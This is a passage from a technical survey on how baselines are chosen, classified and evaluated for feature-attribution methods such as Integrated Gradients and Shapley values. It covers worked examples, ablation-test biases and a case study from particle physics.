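Conditional filling doesn't fit the two-axis scheme. Haug and colleagues write a baseline as a function of the input alone, $B(x)$, but conditional filling needs $B(x,S)$ because its reference also depends on which features are present. With ten features, 1,023 subsets leave at least one feature absent, so a single explanation can involve 1,023 reference distributions. Calling the method dynamic doesn't solve the problem, because the reference depends on the input only when some features are present. When none are, the reference is the whole data distribution, which is the same for every input.

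With conditional filling, the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over all the data, so their totals are comparable across inputs, as they are under a static baseline. To include it in the classification, we must add a fourth question to the three that replaced the two labels: does the baseline distribution depend on which features are present?

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classifies baselines by whether their values are constant and whether different inputs share them. This scheme does have a category for conditional filling. Zeros and means are constant and shared, a blur is constant but not shared, random rows are shared but not constant, and conditional values are neither. Noise centred on the input would also be neither, even though, unlike conditional filling, it ignores which features are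 present, so the scheme groups two very different methods together.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer classification. It groups uniform noise with fixed baselines because neither follows the distribution of the data. It also splits baselines drawn at random from the data into two kinds, depending on whether the absent features all come from one row or each comes from a separately drawn row. In the running example, $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, drawing the features separately turns the background rows $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ into four equally likely baselines, $(0,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(4,0)$ and $(4,4)$. This changes the averaged attributions from $(2,4)$ to $(0,2)$. If inputs share the draw, both kinds are static and stochastic, so the static/dynamic and deterministic/stochastic axes don't distinguish them.

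### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional filling can credit a feature the model ignores. In their example, the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2^2$ and the input is $(5,5)$, which is very rare in the data. Almost all the data is split evenly between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so the average output is about 2.5.

| Features present | Random baseline | Conditional |
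|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 2.5 | 25 |
| $x_2$ only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |

Only the row $(5,5)$ has $x_1=5$, so the conditional output jumps to 25 as soon as $x_1$ joins. The Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(25-2.5)+(25-25)\bigr]=11.25,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. With a random baseline, the attributions are 0 and 22.5.

Such credit may arise because the features are related. Here $x_1=5$ always occurs with $x_2=5$, so knowing $x_1$ is enough to predict the model's output.

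The other is sparse data. If no other row shares any of the input's exact values, any one feature identifies the row. Whichever feature joins first then gets the whole change, so all the features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. In the running example, adding the input $(2,3)$ to the two background rows makes the average output 2. Either feature alone raises it to 6, so the conditional attributions are $(2,2)$. A random baseline over the same three rows gives $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$.

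Sundararajan and Najmi found both kinds of unearned credit in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features, but conditional filling also assigned attributions to the other seven. When they added slight noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Counting nearby values as matches makes the method less sensitive to noise, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

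### The case for conditional filling

Random baselines can create impossible inputs. Suppose a patient is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms, which makes their BMI about 31. If the calculation keeps the patient's height and weight but takes BMI from a random row, the BMI may be 20. No such person can exist, so the training data has no examples to show what the model should predict, but the Shapley formula still uses the model's output. Conditional filling avoids this by choosing BMI values that fit the height and weight. If the features are independent, no impossible combinations arise, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the random and conditional versions give the same attributions.

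Credit for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality without using BMI. Conditional attributions still gave BMI high importance because it is correlated with features that influence the prediction, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. This would mislead a developer looking for errors in the model, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can help detect whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features.

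Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue the opposite, that an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it ignores. These arguments concern different questions, because a random baseline is suited to testing whether the model uses an applicant's sex, and conditional filling to testing whether knowing the applicant's sex helps predict the model's output. I therefore think the unused-feature example is a weaker objection than the sparse-data problem, where the equal attributions answer neither question.

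Practice is also divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for decision trees, use random baselines by default.

Random baselines are much easier to compute, because conditional filling needs a separate distribution for every subset of features. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) approximates these distributions with nearest neighbours. For each subset, it finds the training rows closest to the input on the features present and takes the values of the absent features from those rows. The neighbours can change whenever a feature is added to the subset.

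Lu (2025) argues in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* that random and conditional replacements can both mislead, because the replacement may itself push the prediction one way. Lu's example is a language model that classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Conditional sampling produced the variant "practice is fun but brief", to which the model gave a 51% probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back reduced this to 3%. "Plot" therefore appears to be strong evidence against a negative review, but only because it is compared with "practice".

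Lu concludes that the replacement $x_i'$ for feature $i$ should carry no information about the label $y$, so that $p(y\mid x_i')=p(y)$. To avoid estimating $p(y)$, Lu gives more weight to replacements that make the model's prediction uncertain. The two criteria differ unless the classes are equally common. If 90% of reviews are positive, an uninformative word should leave the probability of a positive review at 90%, but Lu's method gives more weight to a word that moves it to 50%.

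The weighting also breaks completeness. Lu's algorithm multiplies only the output after the replacement by the weight. If the outputs before and after are both 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, the word gets an attribution of $0.8-0.4=0.4$, even though replacing it did not change the output. In tests on five text data sets, the weights improved both random and conditional replacements, but the tests used only the ranking of the words, so they could not detect errors in the size of the attributions. Lu's distinction between replacements that are informative to the model and those that are not is still useful, and neither the two axes nor the three value functions capture it.

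### Five choices that define an attribution

Sarpong and Commey classify whole attribution methods instead of baselines. They describe a method by up to five choices, and a baseline can be part of any of them.

| Choice | Question it answers | Possible role of a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Supplies the absent values |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Is the reference |
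| Path | What route leads to the input? | Is the starting point |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Supplies values for masked features |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | Sets the reference activations, as in DeepLIFT |

The scheme separates explanations that share a baseline but differ in some other way. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi report that Integrated Gradients (IG) gives $(180,36)$ and the Shapley value gives $(170,46)$. The results differ because the two methods take different paths from the baseline to the input. The two-axis scheme correctly classifies the baseline as static and deterministic in both cases, but it cannot explain the difference.

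Sarpong and Commey conclude that people can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the path. For example, IG from a black image and SHAP over a background sample may disagree because of the baseline, the path or both.

However, the choices are not fully independent. A single-baseline value function already contains its reference, and a conditional one leaves no reference to choose apart from the data distribution. The scheme also lists zeros, the population mean, a training sample and structured references such as a blurred image under "reference" without distinguishing them by whether inputs share the reference or whether a second run would reproduce it. The two axes are therefore best seen as subdividing "reference", one of the five choices.

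### What the baseline stands for

We can also sort baselines by the question they help answer. Four kinds cover most of the examples so far, and the table gives two baselines of each kind.

| The baseline stands for | Question | Static and deterministic | In another cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Why this output and not the one without the information? | Black image | Fresh uniform noise for each input |
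| A typical case | Why does this output differ from the usual one? | Mean row | Random sample of training rows |
| The decision threshold | What moved the prediction away from the threshold? | Neutral baseline of Izzo and colleagues | Nearest point in a random collection of boundary points |
| A chosen contrast | Why this output and not the one for a particular alternative? | Average climate of 1850–1880 | The most similar accepted applicants |

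All four kinds appear in the static, deterministic cell, so we can't tell what an attribution means just by knowing that its baseline is in that cell. Zeros and means are the simplest example. If the product in the running example is an advertiser's clicks times the price per click, the attributions for the zero baseline are $(3,3)$, which divide the campaign's whole cost of 6 between clicks and price. With the mean row, $(2,2)$, the attributions divide only the difference between 6 and the 4 that average clicks at an average price would cost. They are $(0,2)$, because the number of clicks was average and only the price was high.

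The zero and mean baselines also differ in whether their attributions depend on how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man, coding men first as 0 and then as 1, and adjusting the model so that its predictions stay the same. With the zero baseline, the attribution for gender is 0 under the first coding and $-10$ under the second. The mean baseline gives the same attribution under both codings, but it represents a person who is half male and half female, which matches nobody in the data.

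People reading the explanations also noticed a difference. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations that differed only in the version of the Shapley value. With the zero baseline, the odds that a participant called an explanation clear were 0.57 times the average. With the mean baseline, they were 1.17 times the average, but this difference is within the margin of error.

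Conversely, the two axes separate some baselines that sorting by value function or by meaning would group together. A full-data average and a 100-row random sample both represent a typical case, but only the sample can change between runs. This difference matters when deciding how far to trust the resulting numbers, though not when choosing what to compare an applicant with.

"Absence" can be defined in more than one way. Ren and colleagues choose the baseline that lets them describe the model's outputs with the fewest interactions between features. For the running example this is $(0,0)$, since setting either feature to zero makes the product zero. For $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$ it is $(2,3)$, even if those are ordinary values in the data. Many inputs must share the baseline, because the simplest description of a single input comes from using that input as its own baseline, which leaves nothing to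 attribute.

With a chosen contrast, the user decides which differences matter. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline to explain why a model detects a tumour in a microscope slide. It rejects the average patch, which can lean towards the more common class, and patches drawn from all slides, which may also show tumours. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a similar case from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

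A feature gets zero attribution when it matches its baseline, and a baseline chosen as a contrast can make use of this. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection with a baseline that copies the applicant's age and other features that the applicant can't change. The explanation then covers only what the applicant could do differently.

The contrast can also be between outputs. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". They count IG among the methods for questions like "Why husky?", although IG always compares the input with a baseline. To contrast two classes $A$ and $B$, we can apply IG to the difference between their scores, and the attributions then add up to

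$$\bigl[f_A(x)-f_B(x)\bigr]-\bigl[f_A(b)-f_B(b)\bigr].$$

The user still has to choose $b$. Naming the other class does not settle which image the photograph is being compared with.

Morasso and colleagues hold that baselines have only one meaning, a point on the decision boundary, which would rule out most of the table. This definition seems too narrow, because a climate scientist asking what has changed since the nineteenth century has no decision boundary to start from.

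Unlike a baseline's position on the two axes, its meaning may not be clear from the program alone. We can test whether a baseline changes between inputs or between runs, but the meaning of a row of zeros depends on the data and the model. In a spam filter that counts words, a row of zeros is an email containing none of those words, so it represents absence. In standardised data, it is the average row. If the model is also a logistic regression with no intercept, it outputs exactly 0.5 for that row, so the zeros represent both a typical case and a point on the decision threshold.

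## How the kinds of baseline perform in experiments

Baselines in the same cell have so far performed differently in tests, which suggests that the two axes don't capture what makes a baseline good. Haug and colleagues tested six of their seven baselines, and one cell contained two of the better ones and one of the worst.

Most of the evidence comes from ablation tests, which rank an input's features by their attributions, replace the top K percent with other values, and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relies on the top-ranked features.

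### Six baselines on tabular data

Haug and colleagues used five data sets, each with between 11 and 561 features, covering human movement, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP for a neural network with one hidden layer, and with Kernel SHAP for a support vector machine. They chose a shallow network because complex networks tend to dampen noise in the input, which would hide the effect of replacing features.

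The test replaced the top features with random noise and tracked the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

| Baseline | Cell in the original taxonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | static, deterministic | good |
| Expectation | static, stochastic | good |
| Blurred | dynamic, stochastic | good |
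| Gaussian | dynamic, stochastic | good |
| Uniform | dynamic, stochastic | often no better than a random control |
| Maximum distance | dynamic, deterministic | often no better than a random control |

Reclassifying the uniform baseline would not make the pattern clearer. If all inputs shared one draw of noise, it would be static and stochastic like the expectation baseline, which did well. The other combinations of properties have one baseline each, so the results cannot separate the effect of the combination from the effect of that baseline. Both static baselines did well, but a row with 1,000 in every column is also static, and nobody would expect it to do well.

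Haug and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. The expectation baseline uses training rows, and the Gaussian baseline uses a bell curve, which they expect to fit many natural quantities reasonably well. Uniform noise may be too simple for columns of very different kinds, and the farthest observation may be an outlier. They leave a detailed test to future work.

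An example shows how uniform noise could be a poor baseline for tabular data. Suppose a linear spam filter has two standardised features with weights 1 and 0.3. The first feature runs from −3 to 3. The second counts a rare word, so it is −0.2 for almost every email but reaches 30 for a few. One email has the values $(1.5,-0.2)$.

| Baseline | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
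| Mean row, $(0,0)$ | 1.5 | −0.06 |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Far end of each range, $(-3,30)$ | 4.5 | −9.1 |

With the last two baselines, the most important fact about this email is that it lacks a word that almost every email lacks. This happens because the second feature has a long tail, so the middle and far end of its range are well away from its ordinary values. Uniform noise is less likely to have this effect in images, because pixels all have the same range.

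Some of the results are of little use for comparing baselines. On the fraud data, all six baselines did equally well. The features came from a principal component analysis, which concentrates much of the variation in the first few columns, and Haug and colleagues suggest that removing those columns would damage any model. The F1 score is also a weak measure for these data because the positive class makes up 99.8% of the rows, so always predicting "positive" would give an F1 of 0.999 for that class. Kernel SHAP did worse as the number of features grew, whatever the baseline, because the number of sampled coalitions did not increase enough.

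The good result for the Gaussian baseline is puzzling, because in a linear model its attributions cancel when averaged, leaving only sampling noise, which tends to be larger for features with large weights. Those features would still rank near the top by absolute value, but about half of them would rank near the bottom by signed value. Haug and colleagues do not state in the article how many draws they used or whether they took absolute values, so it is hard to know what their Gaussian result measures. It may simply reflect that features with large weights matter a lot when noise replaces them.

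### Different winners on images and credit data

Uniform noise did much better on images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested IG on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or their blurred counterparts. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images beat most of the alternatives. Haug and colleagues note the contrast with their own results.

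The same article also tested replacing a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map. A pixel's value can largely be predicted from its neighbours, so removing pixels individually may not remove much information. With boxes, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random-noise attribution map. The object is usually near the middle of the photograph, so even a random map has its centre of mass in roughly the right place. The advantage of uniform noise therefore depended on how the test removed pixels, even with the same network.

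These comparisons tested each baseline at one setting, such as a blur width of 20, and used 500 samples for every method. A constant baseline needs fewer samples than a distribution, so using the same number for both is not entirely fair.

Izzo and colleagues found that the best-performing baseline could change with the data set. They compared their neutral baseline with zeros, averages, the maximum distance baseline and random draws from the data. They used 100 artificial data sets, each with five independent features, and a data set of credit card customers with 23 features, where the model predicted default. They replaced each input's most important features with those features' averages, retrained the model on the altered data, and measured how much performance it lost.

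On the artificial data, random draws from the data came first, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline. On the credit card data, the neutral baseline came first. The two leading baselines had similar scores, and Izzo and colleagues conclude that they rank features equally well. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the credit card test used only about 300 of the 29,351 customers, which makes a narrow lead even less informative.

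They also measured how confident the model remained as they removed features, using the absolute value of the log-odds. Only the neutral baseline gave a steady decline to zero on all the data. If the neutral baseline supplies the replacement values, the decline should end at zero, because that baseline lies on the decision boundary, where the log-odds are zero. The steadiness of the decline is more informative, but it doesn't show that the features are in the right order.

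### Newer results on images

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using IG and two methods that take a different path from the baseline to the input. Guided IG changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and their own Spectral IG brings in the image's broad structure before its fine detail.

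Their score combines two tests. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first, which should make the model's confidence fall quickly. Insertion starts with every pixel replaced and restores the most important ones first, which should make confidence rise quickly. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

| Attribution method | Black image | Mean image | Blurred input |
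|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline. For IG, the mean image scored 74% higher than the black image, and the blurred input scored 12% higher than the mean image. The blurred input is dynamic, while the black image is static and deterministic, as is the mean image if the mean is taken over the whole data set rather than one photograph. In that case, the two static baselines differed more from each other than the mean image did from the blurred input.

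The baseline also affects which attribution method ranks first. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a black image, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. With the mean image, Guided IG ranks first. A researcher who compared the methods using only the usual black image would attribute to Spectral IG's path an advantage that nearly disappears when IG uses a better baseline.

Blur IG starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Much of its advantage may come from this starting point rather than from its path. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, on the same network and data set, Blur IG scored 0.312, against 0.159 for IG with a black image. In the baseline test, ordinary IG reached 0.304 when it started from a blurred image.

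The choice of which output to explain can matter as much as the baseline. When Kim and colleagues attributed the raw class score instead of the probability, Spectral IG's evaluation score fell by 0.129 on average over nine combinations of network and data set. Switching baselines changed IG's evaluation score by at most 0.147. Baseline results from two articles are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same output.

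*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports much smaller differences between some baselines. On EVA-02, one of its image classifiers, black, white, a random colour, the channel mean and the channel median all had deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538, where lower is better. Blurring was slightly worse, at 0.564. Shuffling the image in windows gave the worst deletion score of the twelve baselines, 0.659, but the best result on another measure. On ResNet101, shuffling did worse on that other measure than all five single-colour baselines. The article concludes that the effects depend on the network and are not systematic.

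### Several baselines at once

Using several baselines seems to help more consistently than choosing any particular one. Tran and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with their weighted version of it, using the same six baselines for both. On seven networks, weighting reduced the average deletion score from 0.058 to 0.043, with improvements ranging from 19% to 36%.

The weights come from masking pixels, so a test that replaces no pixels is more informative. Tran and colleagues also measured how much of the highest-ranked area lay on the labelled object. The average rose from 0.407 to 0.455, and every network improved. This makes it less likely that the gains are merely an artifact of the deletion test, though a model may also rely on the background, which this measure doesn't count.

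Another of their comparisons separates the effect of using several baselines from the effect of weighting them. It uses IDGI, a variant of IG that weights each step of the path by how much the output changes there.

| Version of IDGI | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.0695 | 0.532 |
| Six baselines, equal weights | 0.0526 | 0.612 |
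| Six baselines, chosen weights | 0.0501 | 0.620 |

Almost 90% of the improvement in both columns came from using six baselines instead of one. Choosing the weights added only a little, though it requires the most computation. The six baselines mix static, dynamic and random references, so the gain isn't evidence that any one kind is better than the others.

### When two baselines agree

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) report that IG's rankings of the channels in brain recordings agreed closely whether the baseline was zeros or Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They measured agreement between the two rankings, not the quality of either. They had trained the neural network to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy controls, using recordings with 19 channels, one for each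 electrode on the scalp.

Some of this agreement follows from how they computed the rankings. They standardised every channel, then averaged the absolute attributions over time, recordings and people. Suppose the model is linear, and both the signal $x_i$ and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average absolute attributions are then

$$\mathbb{E}|w_ix_i|\approx0.80\,|w_i|,\qquad \mathbb{E}|w_i(x_i-\varepsilon_i)|\approx1.13\,|w_i|.$$

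The noise makes every attribution larger by the same factor, so both baselines rank the channels by the size of their weights. Their explanations of any single recording could still differ greatly.

It is also unclear what the second baseline was. The methods section describes it as Gaussian noise, which suggests that it ignores the input, but the results section describes baselines specific to each subject, which suggests that it is dynamic. In either case, Šarčević and Frid show that their overall ranking was not very sensitive to the choice of baseline, but they don't show that either baseline gives a good explanation.

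### The test needs a baseline of its own

An ablation test needs a replacement value for each feature it removes, and choosing that value raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. If the replacement resembles the baseline used to compute one of the attributions, that attribution has an advantage in the test.

The running example, $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, where the output is 6, shows how large this advantage can be. We compute attributions against each of the two background rows, then remove the higher-ranked feature by replacing it with its value from one row or the other.

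| Baseline | Attributions | Removed first | Output with replacement from $(0,4)$ | Output with replacement from $(4,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,4)$ | $(7,-1)$ | feature 1 | 0 | 12 |
| $(4,0)$ | $(-3,9)$ | feature 2 | 8 | 0 |

Each baseline gets a perfect result when the test uses that baseline's own values. When the test uses the other row's values instead, removing the supposedly most important feature raises the output.

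For a linear model, we can prove that no baseline beats the replacement value in its own deletion test. Let $r$ be the row of replacement values. Replacing the features in a set $S$ changes the output to

$$f(x)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\qquad a_i=w_i(x_i-r_i).$$

To make the output as low as possible after any number of removals, we must remove the features with the largest $a_i$ first. With $r$ as the baseline, IG and the Shapley value both give feature $i$ an attribution of exactly $a_i$, so no other baseline can produce a better order.

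*Back to the Baseline* proves two cases of this kind. When zeros replace the features, the best order follows $w_ix_i$, which favours IG with a zero baseline. When the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the article concludes that the best order follows the weights alone, which favours methods that rank by gradient. Only the weights matter in the second case, but the formula above gives the reverse order. The noise adds ½ on average, so $r_i=x_i+\tfrac12$ and $a_i=-\tfrac12w_i$. A deletion test should therefore begin with the most negative weight, because adding noise to that feature lowers the output most on average. The two replacements still favour different attributions after this correction, which is the article's main point.

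Its experiments show the same dependence in real networks. The researchers compared over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the deletion test with eleven replacements, including zeros, average colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. Rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer, a network with a very different design.

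Insertion gave more stable rankings on ResNet50, but this stability may reflect how the network handles strange images rather than which pixels it used for the original photograph. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so methods score higher if they quickly restore something familiar to the network. In the article, about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still unlike anything in the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

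An earlier group proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score so that rankings would not depend on the replacement, but *Back to the Baseline* tried ten replacements on twelve methods and found that the rankings still changed. Kim and colleagues use the same difference as their main score and say that it cancels biases from altering the images, so their ranking of baselines might also change with another replacement.

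### How the objection changes the earlier results

The most direct sign of this bias is the blurred baseline's performance in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where it matched the best baselines when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would likewise do better if noise replaced the pixels, but does not test it.

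The mean test may also have favoured the two winners in that article. In a linear model, averaging attributions over many training images is the same as using the mean image as the baseline, which is close to the replacement used in the mean test. Averaging over uniform noise is the same as using mid-grey, which is probably not far from the mean image either. A black image is farther away. The network was not linear, so this can only be part of the explanation, but it predicts the same winners without assuming that their attributions are better.

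The same doubt applies to the hypothesis of Haug and colleagues. They standardised their continuous features, which puts both zeros and the average of a large random sample at the centre of the data. If the noise in their test also had a mean of zero, the constant and expectation baselines were close to the average replacement value, while uniform noise and distant observations could be far from it. The same baselines would then do best whether performance depends on closeness to the data or closeness to the replacement. A test that replaced features with values far from the data could distinguish the two explanations.

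*Back to the Baseline* proposes a replacement image that depends on the network. It searches for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that the layer receives no evidence for any class. This is a sensible definition of an empty image, because a picture that looks empty to people may not be empty to the network. In the paper's tests, the classifier confidently assigned classes to most of the usual replacement images. The new image removed more information than the others and stayed closer to the training data. But it is still a particular replacement, so the argument for linear models applies to it too, and an attribution that used it as the baseline would have an advantage.

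Filling the gap with realistic content also has a drawback, because it can make a correct explanation fail the test. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and the explanation correctly highlights the snow. An image generator filling that area would probably paint more snow, so the prediction would hardly change.

### Retraining the model

A model's accuracy can fall in an ablation test because important features were removed or because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate these causes. It replaces the top-ranked features in both the training and the test data, then trains a new model on the altered training data, so the replacement values are no longer unfamiliar at test time. If the new model's accuracy is still low, the removed features probably contained information that the remaining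 ones lack.

Retraining answers one objection, but ROAR then measures what a model could learn from the remaining data rather than what the original model used. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a data set with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. A correct explanation gives all the credit to the first feature. When that feature is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the second and be almost as accurate, so the correct explanation can score poorly.

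The choice of replacement can still bias the result. For example, a spam filter might have features that are 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, with a certain word occurring in 10% of emails. With a zero baseline, an absent word gets no attribution, so the test removes only words that are present. If the test replaces this word's value with its mean, 0.1, the new model can learn that 0.1 means the word was present. The model then loses no information about the word, and the explanation gets a poor score even if it was right.

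With the mean row as the baseline, absent words also get attributions, so the test may replace some of the zeros with 0.1 too. A value of 0.1 then no longer indicates whether the word was present, and the new model becomes less accurate. The mean baseline would score better than the zero baseline partly because the test uses the mean as its replacement. Izzo and colleagues used averages as replacements, though most of their features were probably not yes-or-no features.

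The positions of the replaced pixels can leak information in the same way, since an attribution map often follows the outline of the object. To limit this leakage, Kim and colleagues also used ROAD, a test that compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. On ResNet18, Blur IG scored 0.252 and IG with a black image scored 0.151. The advantage of starting from a blurred image persisted in this test, although the two methods also use different paths. ROAD may not be neutral either, because it replaces each missing pixel with an estimate based on neighbouring pixels instead of a fixed colour, which is similar to blurring.

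### Tests without replacement values

A test can avoid replacement values by checking whether the explanation highlights the object in the photograph, as Tran and colleagues did with their overlap score. Such a test is valid only if the model uses the object to make its prediction.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how this assumption can fail. The researchers altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct answer, then trained a network on them to more than 99% accuracy. Expected Gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, outlined the digits and looked more convincing. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so a score for overlap with the digit would have rated the wrong explanation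 higher.

Haug and colleagues also suggest randomisation tests, which compare the attributions for a trained network with those for a network with random weights, on the view that an explanation of the trained network should look different. These tests can expose a method like the edge detector, whose output is the same for both networks. They are less helpful for choosing between baselines, because two baselines can both pass while ranking the features in opposite orders. Failing the test is not always conclusive either. In an experiment in the same article, on a specially constructed set of digits, Expected Gradients gave very similar maps for a random network and an accurate one, because the pixels that revealed the answer were scattered like noise across the image.

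## Choosing, comparing and reporting baselines

Choosing a baseline well means first identifying the question the explanation has to answer, then deciding whether the baseline should be static or dynamic, and deterministic or stochastic. The following steps are a synthesis rather than a published protocol.

1. State the comparison that the explanation should make.
2. Decide whether explanations must be comparable across inputs.
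3. Decide whether one reference can represent the comparison or whether it takes a distribution.
4. Set the number of draws from the error that the user can tolerate.
5. Check the model's output at the baseline.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second defensible baseline.

The first step, stating the question, rules out most candidate baselines. It helps to write the question as "why this output and not the one for X?", where X is the baseline. The documentation of Alibi, a Python library of explanation methods, considers a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. A black baseline gives every dark pixel zero attribution, although darkness is probably the main evidence for night. If the question is "why night and not day?", daytime photographs make a better baseline, because a dark sky differs from them and can receive attribution.

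The second step is to decide whether the baseline may change with the input. A bank explaining a rejection to one applicant can compare that person with similar applicants it accepted, but an auditor comparing the rejections of two groups needs the same baseline for everyone.

In the third step, the wording of the question usually determines whether to use one baseline or several. If the question is about a single case, such as the climate of 2025, that case is the baseline, and averaging over other years would change the question. If it is about a kind of case, such as accepted applicants, any single member will match the input on some features by chance, and the attribution will miss those features.

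The number of draws depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose the averaged attributions of two features differ by $g$, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of $s$ from one draw to the next. To put the gap two standard errors away from zero takes about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2s}{g}\right)^2$$

draws. In the running example, the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the first attribution minus the second is 8 against the row $(0,4)$ and $-12$ against $(4,0)$. This gives $g=2$ and $s=10$, so ranking the features takes about 100 draws. If the gap were a tenth as large, it would take 10,000, and the user might prefer to report a tie. A pilot run of a few dozen draws gives rough values for $s$ and $g$, though a small $g$ will itself be uncertain.

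### What the output at the baseline is for

Researchers disagree about the fifth step. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted an output near zero at the baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek start from the output, defining the reference as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) calls the near-zero rule a mistake and holds that users should "completely disregard the output" and choose any image that suits their needs as the baseline.

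The article is right that a useful baseline need not have an output near zero, but the output should not be disregarded completely. The average map of 1850–1880 had an output of 14.1°C and could still be used to answer a sensible question about warming. Without that figure, a reader could not tell that the attributions divide up 1.3°C of warming and not the whole 15.4°C. And if the question is about a decision threshold, the model's output for an input determines whether that input is a suitable baseline.

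The check can also give a reason to change the baseline. In the running example, the output is 4 at the mean row but 0 at both background rows, so someone who wants a typical case would do better to use each background row as a baseline and average the attributions.

The last step is necessary because a question stated in words rarely specifies exactly one baseline. "Accepted applicants" could mean those accepted last year or everyone accepted since the bank opened. The second baseline should come from another reading of the same question. If the user asked about accepted applicants, a second run against zeros would answer a different question.

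### Particle physics: averaging over background events

Physicists searching for new particles have to pick out a few interesting collisions, the signal, from a much larger number of ordinary ones, the background. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to do this using about half a million simulated collisions, where the signal was a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks. They wanted to know which differences between signal and background events the network uses to tell them apart.

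A row of zeros is not a suitable baseline here because some of the features never take the value 0. For others, such as an angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, zero is a particular direction, not a lack of information. A row of zeros also doesn't generally describe a physical event. A single background event would be physical, but if it had a high total transverse momentum (the summed momentum across the beam), the explanation would attribute little to that feature. Bardhan and colleagues therefore drew 20 events from each of ten background processes, computed Integrated Gradients (IG) against each of the 200, and averaged the results. They did this for 5,000 signal events and averaged again to rank the features.

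A linear model shows why this suits the question. After both averages, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\bigl(\text{mean in signal}-\text{mean in background}\bigr),$$

whereas a zero baseline gives $w_i$ times the mean in the signal. A feature that averages 100 in both classes gets an attribution of 0 from the first and $100w_i$ from the second, although its average does nothing to separate them.

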